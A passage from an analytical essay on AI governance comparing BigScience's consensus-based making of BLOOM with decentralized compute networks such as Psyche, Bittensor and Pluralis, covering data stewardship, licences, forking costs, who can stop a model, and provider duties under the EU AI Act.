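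1. The station, as rights-holder, decides whether to share them.
2. A provider, which could be the station or an archive, sets conditions such as research use only.
3. A host, preferably in the same region, stores the transcripts and passes on the conditions.
4. A modeler, the developer who wants to train on them, signs an agreement to respect those conditions.

A Data Stewardship Organization, advised by lawyers and advocacy groups, would bring these parties together to discuss rules and would supply standard contracts. If a listener found his medical history in a transcript, the host would have to remove it, and the modeler might have to replace its old copy after a fixed period. The plan would not remove what an already trained model had learned from the text.

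Participants' objections changed the plan's values. People with ties to Africa and South-East Asia warned that outsiders could exploit fully open data, and called for the benefits to be shared fairly. The final list of values includes "just rewards", a right to share in the money and social benefits from one's language and data.

BigScience couldn't fully establish the organisation before training began, so it used simpler measures, such as asking the newspaper *Le Monde* and some other providers for permission and keeping sources separate until late in the processing. It released 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS and held back the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original owners. The people who wrote most of the web pages never had a chance to consent, and Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that finding them would be nearly impossible.

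### Architecture and post-training

The architecture group chose between designs mostly by experiment. For *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), Le Scao, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and compared their average scores on 27 English-language tasks. ALiBi, a method of representing how far apart words are, scored 43.7, and the next best method scored 41.7. The group published its models, its code and the notes from its weekly meetings. According to *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), a task force within the group studied the training objective on hardware from the TPU Research Cloud. BigScience therefore did not depend entirely on Jean Zay for its experiments.

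BigScience could not use the tests to decide what the model was for. Training on 13 languages instead of English alone lowered the English score from 41.7 to 38.6. Guessing would score 33.3, so the multilingual model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. A team that wanted the best English model would have dropped the other languages, but BigScience kept them because its participants wanted a model for more of the world.

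Many people also contributed to post-training. At a series of hackathons, participants wrote more than 2,000 prompts for over 170 English datasets. BigScience then extended the collection to other languages and used it to train BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions better. The prompts excluded harmful content, but they were designed to teach skills such as translation, summarising and answering questions rather than a position on contested issues.

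### A licence with conditions

BigScience tried to limit harmful uses of BLOOM through the Responsible AI Licence, which lets anyone use the model free of charge but forbids 13 kinds of use. The restrictions also cover models made from BLOOM, for example by fine-tuning it or training another model on its outputs. Participants based the restrictions on the charter and the model card, which describes BLOOM's intended uses and limits. Members of several groups wrote the model card together in live sessions. *Stronger Together* (2023), a paper that Hugging Face funded, deals with how charters, licences and technical documentation can support one another.

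The licence was a compromise between participants' commitment to openness and their worries about misuse. People who want fully open models can object that open-source licences, as usually defined, don't restrict how software is used. BigScience released BLOOM's source code under an open-source licence, Apache 2.0, and attached the restrictions only to the model. Covenant AI used an Apache licence for its model.

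A second objection is that the licence may stop only people who obey licences. Its terms won't deter a fraudster who downloads BLOOM, but they may lead a hospital's lawyers to reject a harmless project. An advantage of the licence is that the model can still discuss any subject. A novelist can use it to write a poisoner's dialogue without being refused, while anyone who uses it for a forbidden purpose breaks a contract.

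### Uneven influence

Akiki and colleagues could identify only 365 contributors to BigScience's released work among the more than 1,200 people who registered. They lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Most of the people who answered the exit survey had joined as volunteers, and BigScience had no way to pay contributors. That favours people with spare time or an employer who lets them take part.

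The survey had only 24 respondents, who were probably among the most committed participants. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project. Respondents complained about poor communication between groups, the dominance of English and the difficulty of joining late. Most wanted somewhat more steering in future.

Hugging Face had the most influence. When consensus took too long and a deadline was near, the company often assigned its own resources to solve the problem, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without this. Two of its employees managed the programme. Author lists suggest that its staff also did much of the work. Eight of the architecture paper's 19 authors were from Hugging Face, including four of the five marked as equal lead contributors. The ROOTS paper also marks five equal lead contributors, four of them from Hugging Face.

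The French institutions GENCI and IDRIS influenced the project mainly through the schedule. The data had to be ready when the supercomputer was available, so groups that should have worked one after another had to work at the same time. The data-governance group, for example, was still designing rules while others collected the data. The schedule limited how long participants could deliberate, even if the institutions never asked for a particular dataset.

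### BLOOM's performance and upkeep

On HELM, a set of English-language tests, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than newer English models such as OPT, which Meta had released in 2022. It was among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average.

Consensus was probably not the main reason for BLOOM's weak scores. BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens, or about two per parameter, compared with about 15 per parameter for Covenant-72B. Research published during BLOOM's training suggested that models of its size needed far more text, but by then BigScience could add only 25 billion tokens of repeated data. Its choice to include many languages also lowered the English scores.

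Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM for stereotypes by checking whether it rated a stereotyped sentence as more likely than an altered version. It did so 49.8% of the time in English and 50.6% in French, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference. They caution that the test covers only some kinds of use. The test also leaves out 44 of the model's languages, including those with the least text in ROOTS.

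Keeping a model up to date takes money and staff, and BigScience had neither of its own. It never became a legal entity, partly because setting one up would have taken too long. Its organised work mostly ended with a workshop in May 2022, before BLOOM's release in July, though some groups carried on. One online service needed 16 GPUs just to run the model. Volunteers would have needed another computing grant and enough people willing to start again to correct a serious flaw by retraining. Some of the community moved on to two follow-up projects, BigCode and BigLAM. A company like Nous Research can more easily replace a model, as it did when it followed Hermes 4 with Hermes 4.3.

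### Four questions for the networks

BigScience and the compute networks differ most in what happens to someone who disagrees:

| | BigScience | INTELLECT models | Psyche | Bittensor subnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose? | Any participant, within the founders' goal | Prime Intellect's team; anyone can publish an environment | Nous Research; contributors can post ideas on its forum | Anyone who can pay to start a subnet |
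| Who may object? | Participants, who were owed an answer | Contributors, by leaving | Contributors, by leaving or posting | Miners by leaving, validators through their scores, investors by selling |
| Who decides? | Working groups by consensus, with Hugging Face stepping in at deadlines | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | The subnet's owner, under rules that two keyholders can change |
| Who can see the reasons? | Anyone who reads the working documents | Readers of the technical reports | Readers of the company's posts | Anyone can often read the scoring code, but the owner need not explain it |

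Suppose Ana thinks a dataset treats disabled people's views on assisted dying unfairly. At BigScience, she could have joined the data group without owning a GPU, explained the problem in a shared document and suggested other sources. The group would have owed her a reply, though not agreement. On Psyche, she could withdraw her GPU or post on the forum, but Nous Research would not owe her a reply.

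Anyone who can afford it can start a Bittensor subnet with their own scoring rule without others' agreement, an option BigScience did not offer. Bittensor's blockchain also records how each validator scored the miners, whereas a reader of BigScience's documents would have to search through many comments to learn why a group rejected an idea.

### Could competing runs replace negotiation?

Defenders of the networks can reply that deliberation is too slow. BigScience took about 18 months to produce BLOOM, while Prime Intellect released all three INTELLECT models in about 12 months. Consensus can also produce a compromise that nobody much likes. If running a training network were cheap enough, people who disagreed could each train their own model and let users choose. A religious group would not have to persuade secular researchers to include its texts, and neither side could block the other.

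This is a good argument for post-training, which is cheap enough for many groups to attempt. A hospice and a church would gain little from negotiating a single assistant that satisfied both.

The argument for competition is less convincing for pretraining. BLOOM used more than a million GPU-hours, but three fluent speakers could add a language to it by volunteering their time. Under competition, they would have to pay for their own training run or find an investor willing to fund one. Small languages can also benefit from sharing a model with larger ones. BLOOM translated well from Galician, which was not in its training data, probably because it had learned the closely related Portuguese.

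Competing runs also have to produce models with different values, which the networks' runs have rarely done so far. It may be best for many people to negotiate the data for a shared base model and then make competing assistants from it.

### Combining compute and consultation

Some projects from 2025 and 2026 combine parts of the two approaches. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub lets outsiders write training objectives, but the company chose which ones to use for INTELLECT-3. Nous Research opened a forum thread about Psyche's next training run, but the thread had no replies after a year. Bittensor's planned governance system would hold votes on changes to the blockchain, not on a model's data or refusals.

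A network could adopt some of BigScience's rules without owning a supercomputer. The run creator could publish a draft dataset, let any three fluent speakers add a language, and answer objections in public before training starts. Participants could then approve the final mix through a questionnaire, as BigScience's participants did with their charter.

The questionnaire would be harder to run on an open network, where one person can register many accounts. The organisers would have to verify identities or limit votes to people others could vouch for. If they allocated votes by number of GPUs instead, they would avoid the problem of fake accounts but let the richest contributors decide, and a Yoruba speaker with only a laptop would have no vote.

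The timing of its computing grant may also have helped BigScience. GENCI committed time on Jean Zay before participants chose the data, so they could argue about sources without bargaining for GPUs. On a network where contributors can leave at any time, the owner of half the machines could threaten to withdraw them unless the others accepted a different dataset. A run creator could reduce this risk by asking large contributors to commit their GPUs before the consultation begins, though some might refuse to do so before seeing the data.

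## Who owns the finished model, who can change it, and who answers for it?

Unlike BigScience's participants, contributors to the compute networks mostly can't dispute a dataset before training begins. But if a run creator publishes the finished weights, people who dislike the model can download a copy and retrain it, which programmers call forking. Forking requires no permission beyond the licence and leaves the original model unchanged.

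### What a copy requires

To change a copy of the model, a group needs the weights, a licence that allows changes, and computing power. It doesn't need the original data or training code, but without them it has to guess which earlier choices produced the behaviour it wants to change.

| | INTELLECT-3 | Hermes 4.3 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published, also in compressed versions | Published, also from earlier points in training |
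| Licence | Not named in the technical report | Apache 2.0 | Apache |
| Pretraining data | Z.ai's | ByteDance's | Named web collection (DCLM) |
| Post-training data | Mostly public collections | No dataset linked from the download page | Open collections |
| Training code | Published | Environments and Hermes 4 code published | Method and settings described in a paper |
| Computing power | Not supplied | Not supplied | Not supplied |

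The Apache licence lets people use, change and sell copies for any lawful purpose, whereas BigScience's licence forbade some uses of BLOOM. The Apache licence's copyright permission is also irrevocable, so a company that regrets a release can take down its download page but can't cancel other people's rights. Anyone who forks INTELLECT-3 should check the terms for both Prime Intellect's model and Z.ai's base model.

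Nous Research's download page for Hermes 4.3 doesn't link to the full training data, but Teknium and colleagues link to a public Hermes 3 dataset, much of which they reused in Hermes 4. *Covenant-72B* gives dissenters the most to work with, because checkpoints from earlier in its pretraining are also public. A group that dislikes the instruction data in the final stage could start from a checkpoint saved before that stage and finish the training differently.

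### What it costs to change a copy

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic in training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change.

| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, pretraining | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
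| Hermes 4 70B, post-training | 70 billion | 56 billion | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B-Chat, fine-tuning | 72.7 billion | 14.8 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B, final pretraining stage | 72.7 billion | 14.2 billion | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| 50,000 new example answers | 72.7 billion | 50 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Post-training Hermes 4 70B took about a twentieth as much computing as pretraining Covenant-72B. Teknium and colleagues report that the post-training used 12,864 B200 GPU-hours, which would cost about $51,000 at an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. At the same speed and price, pretraining Covenant-72B would take about 262,000 GPU-hours and cost a little over $1 million, not counting staff or failed experiments.

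A narrower change costs much less. Suppose Ana's group finds Covenant-72B-Chat one-sided about assisted dying and writes 50,000 better answers of 1,000 tokens each. Training on them once would take about 12 GPU-hours, or an hour and a half on a machine with eight B200s. Writing and checking the answers would cost the group far more than the training.

The job is small because the model already learned arguments for both sides in pretraining, and the new examples only change which arguments it tends to give.

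The effects of pretraining data are harder to undo. Every page slightly changed the same 72.7 billion weights, and no one knows how to cleanly remove a whole collection's influence from them. A group that wanted a model that had never seen DCLM would have to pay for a whole new run from random weights. It couldn't even repeat the original pretraining for INTELLECT-3 or Hermes 4.3, because it would need text that neither Prime Intellect nor Nous Research has published.

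Adding data takes less computing than removing it. Training Covenant-72B on another 50 billion tokens in a neglected language would take about 4.5% as much computing as the original pretraining. But many languages don't have 50 billion tokens of text online, and some of what the model learned from outsiders' accounts of a community would probably remain.

### How much pressure a copy puts on the run creator

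Unlike a vote, copying lets a minority have its own model without making the majority accept it. For example, Ana's group and a group that opposes assisted dying could each retrain Covenant-72B-Chat and publish its own version.

Most people still get the original model by default, though. Someone who uses Prime Intellect's chat website gets the company's version of INTELLECT-3 and may never hear of a fork. A run creator that gives its model away also doesn't lose a sale when someone copies it, so the threat of a fork gives it little reason to change the original. Similarly, control of Bittensor didn't change when Covenant AI left the network.

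Copies also become outdated, so a group that wants to keep up needs newer base models. Prime Intellect and Nous Research both got theirs from Chinese companies that could stop publishing weights. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralized training would matter more if the usual publishers of open models stopped. People who wanted a new base model would then have to pool their machines and pretrain one, which would cost much more than forking an existing one.

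### Models that nobody can copy

Published weights make it hard to pay the people who trained a model, because a rival can host the same model without paying them. Pluralis' *A Third Path* proposes that no participant should be able to obtain all the weights. Customers would have to use the model through the network, and their payments would go to the people who trained it. Someone with a good idea and no money could then attract GPU owners by offering them a share in the finished model.

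Pluralis built Agora with this in mind and used it to train Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026. A contributor's machine held only one stage at a time, but a contributor might collect several over time by leaving and rejoining. Of the 208 clients admitted to the run, 106 rejoined at least once.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose changing the pieces every so often so that pieces from different moments don't fit together. To see how this can work, imagine a model with two stages, the first of which multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 5:

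original: 6 × 5 = 30

after one change: 12 × 2.5 = 30

after another change: 18 × 1.667 = 30

Users get the same answer each time. But a thief who took the first stage after one change and the second stage after another would get 12 × 1.667 = 20, which is wrong. The large tables of numbers in real stages can be disguised on the same principle. Long and colleagues report that changing the pieces every 30 seconds makes answers 3% slower and uses 10% more GPU memory. The changes add 1.6% to training time.

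Avraham and colleagues describe this method as an extension of Agora and don't list it among the settings for the Pluralis-8B run. They also write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", which is true of contributors but doubtful for Pluralis. The company ran all the machines for the first and last stages and four in each middle stage. Its machines saved copies of the stages every 500 steps, so it had every piece needed to assemble the model.

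Other designs divide the work but still produce a complete copy of the model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a test in which each worker trained one block of a model and a coordinator assembled the whole. Unlike the workers, whoever ran the coordinator could take the model away.

### Who may use the model, and who votes?

Pluralis says on its website that models should be "owned by the collective". The Agora report doesn't specify what contributors to Pluralis-8B own, who may use the model, who receives any income from it, or whether anyone will release the weights.

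Pluralis could be the largest owner even under a rule that sounds fair, such as dividing ownership by the computing power each party supplied. In the period Avraham and colleagues measured, Pluralis ran all the machines for the first and last stages, which provided about 30% of the total computing power. Its 20 machines in the middle stages would add to that share, while 176 operators would split the contributors' share.

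Someone can also own part of a model without having a say in what it does, just as some company shares pay dividends but carry no vote. Pluralis' *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* promises "partial model ownership and governance", but the Agora report describes no vote on the data, the objective or the model's behaviour. Tokens in other networks don't give a direct vote on behaviour either. Nous Research has described no voting token for Psyche, and Bittensor's tokens affect which subnets get funding and who owns them.

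If Pluralis introduced votes, a minority of owners would depend on them more than it would if the weights were public. Suppose an insurance company offers the network a large contract on condition that the model refuses to discuss assisted dying, and owners with 60% of the votes accept. The owners with the other 40% can't take a copy and train it to answer, so they must either get the majority's permission to run a second version or start again with a new model.

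Splitting the model across a network also has drawbacks for users. A hospice couldn't keep patients' questions on its own computer, because the network's machines would have to process them. Researchers could ask the model questions but couldn't study its weights. If every machine holding a particular stage of the model left the network and no one had saved that stage, the remaining stages would be of little use.

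In return, the network might earn enough to pretrain models that nobody would otherwise pay for, and a fraudster couldn't download the model and train away its refusals. A network could keep some of both advantages while promising to publish the weights after two years, or as soon as it shuts down. Contributors would need someone they trusted to keep a complete copy until then.

### Who can switch a model off?

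*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) warns that when models are trained collectively, no single party may be able to stop them. It argues that collective training networks would still be safer than today's centralized companies, because they would be more transparent and would spread governance and access among more people. This safety advantage depends on contributors having real power to act on what they see, which the Agora run didn't give them.

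Kryś and colleagues are more worried. They cite proposals that governments should be able to shut down the training and use of a dangerous model. A government can at least approach the data centres that run an ordinary open model at scale, but if a peer-to-peer network both trained and ran the model, there might be no obvious organisation to approach.

| | Who can stop training? | Who can stop people using the model? |
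|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 | The company | Nobody can recall downloaded copies, though companies can stop hosting them |
| Agora, as Pluralis ran it in 2026 | Pluralis | Pluralis, as long as only it runs the first and last stages |
| A fully peer-to-peer network | Participants, if enough of them leave | Participants, if enough of them leave and nobody has a full copy |

Existing training runs can therefore still be stopped. If its run had gone wrong, Pluralis could have stopped it by turning off its own machines or refusing to renew contributors' credentials. This control also makes Pluralis's claim to be collective less convincing.

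Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralization. Cheap, collectively owned models could help individuals and countries avoid losing economic and political power to a few AI providers. Countries could also train a model together while each keeps its data at home. The researchers don't take a position on whether decentralization is good overall, but suggest judging it by how much it adds to existing risks. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the best ones and defences improve.

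### Who is the provider under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. A provider is a person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even for free. These duties also apply to providers outside the EU that offer their models there.

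The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land reports that this is an "indicative criterion", so a model's abilities can still matter. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) expects further revisions as the technology develops.

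The Act itself sets a second threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties such as assessing and reducing that risk.

Covenant-72B's pretraining took nearly five times the 10²³ guideline but only about a twentieth of 10²⁵. Covenant AI chose the data and published the model, so it is the most likely provider. The miners supplied machines and updates but didn't put the model on the market. Covenant AI's duties under the Act wouldn't end when it left Bittensor, since they depend on who published the model rather than which network trained it.

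An open-source exemption would relieve Covenant AI of some paperwork. Providers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

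Pluralis-8B took about 3.1 × 10²² operations to train, roughly a third of the guideline, so Pluralis probably owes none of these duties for it. A model that took ten times as many operations would exceed the guideline. If Pluralis kept that model's weights inside the network, which is what lets a network charge for its model, it couldn't use the open-source exemption and would owe more duties.

According to the European Commission, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if their changes are significant. Its guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing used to train the original model. Training on Ana's 50,000 answers would take less than a ten-thousandth of that computing, yet it could completely change how the model discusses assisted dying. The threshold makes sense if the aim is to regulate a model's capabilities, which her training barely affects.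 But it also means that people can change a model's values with far less computing than the threshold. If a hospice then offered the changed model to patients, other parts of the Act and ordinary liability law could still apply.

### A run with no identifiable creator

Suppose an anonymous programmer publishes a smart contract that starts a training run. Token holders vote on the data, 2,000 people supply GPUs, and the finished model stays on their machines. Training it takes more than 10²³ operations, and people in the EU can pay to use it through several websites.

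A regulator looking for the provider could consider four groups:

- The programmer wrote the rules for the run but may be impossible to find and may have had nothing to do with the model's release.
- The token holders chose the data, so a court might treat them together as a body that developed the model. Someone who bought a few tokens as an investment could then share duties they had never heard of.
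- The GPU owners did the computing, but each of them saw only a small part of the training.
- The website operators sell access, which makes them the easiest to identify, though they may know nothing about the training data.

The regulator would probably do best to start with the website operators. It could order them to stop selling access in the EU, but that wouldn't produce the missing data summary or stop people from connecting to the network directly.

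The regulator might not notice the run until then. Kryś and colleagues warn about "compute structuring", in which developers split one training run among several cloud companies to avoid attention. If 70 participants had shared Covenant-72B's pretraining equally, each would have done about 7 × 10²¹ operations, far below the guideline. The total would still count legally, but no single cloud company would have seen it. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for matching patterns of data traffic, which would require them to share information.

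Registration alone might not identify contributors either. Pluralis tied each Agora contributor to an online account, yet Avraham and colleagues write that many of the 176 operators "are unknown to us personally". A regulator would at least know to ask Pluralis, because it organised the run.

A network could set up a cooperative to keep decisions shared while giving the regulator someone to ask. Its members would vote on the data and the refusal policy, and the cooperative would publish the model under its own name, keep the required records and answer complaints. It would need staff, money and the power to stop a training run if members made a dangerous or illegal choice. Members would have to trust the cooperative with that power, so they should decide in advance when it may stop a run and how they can replace the people in charge.
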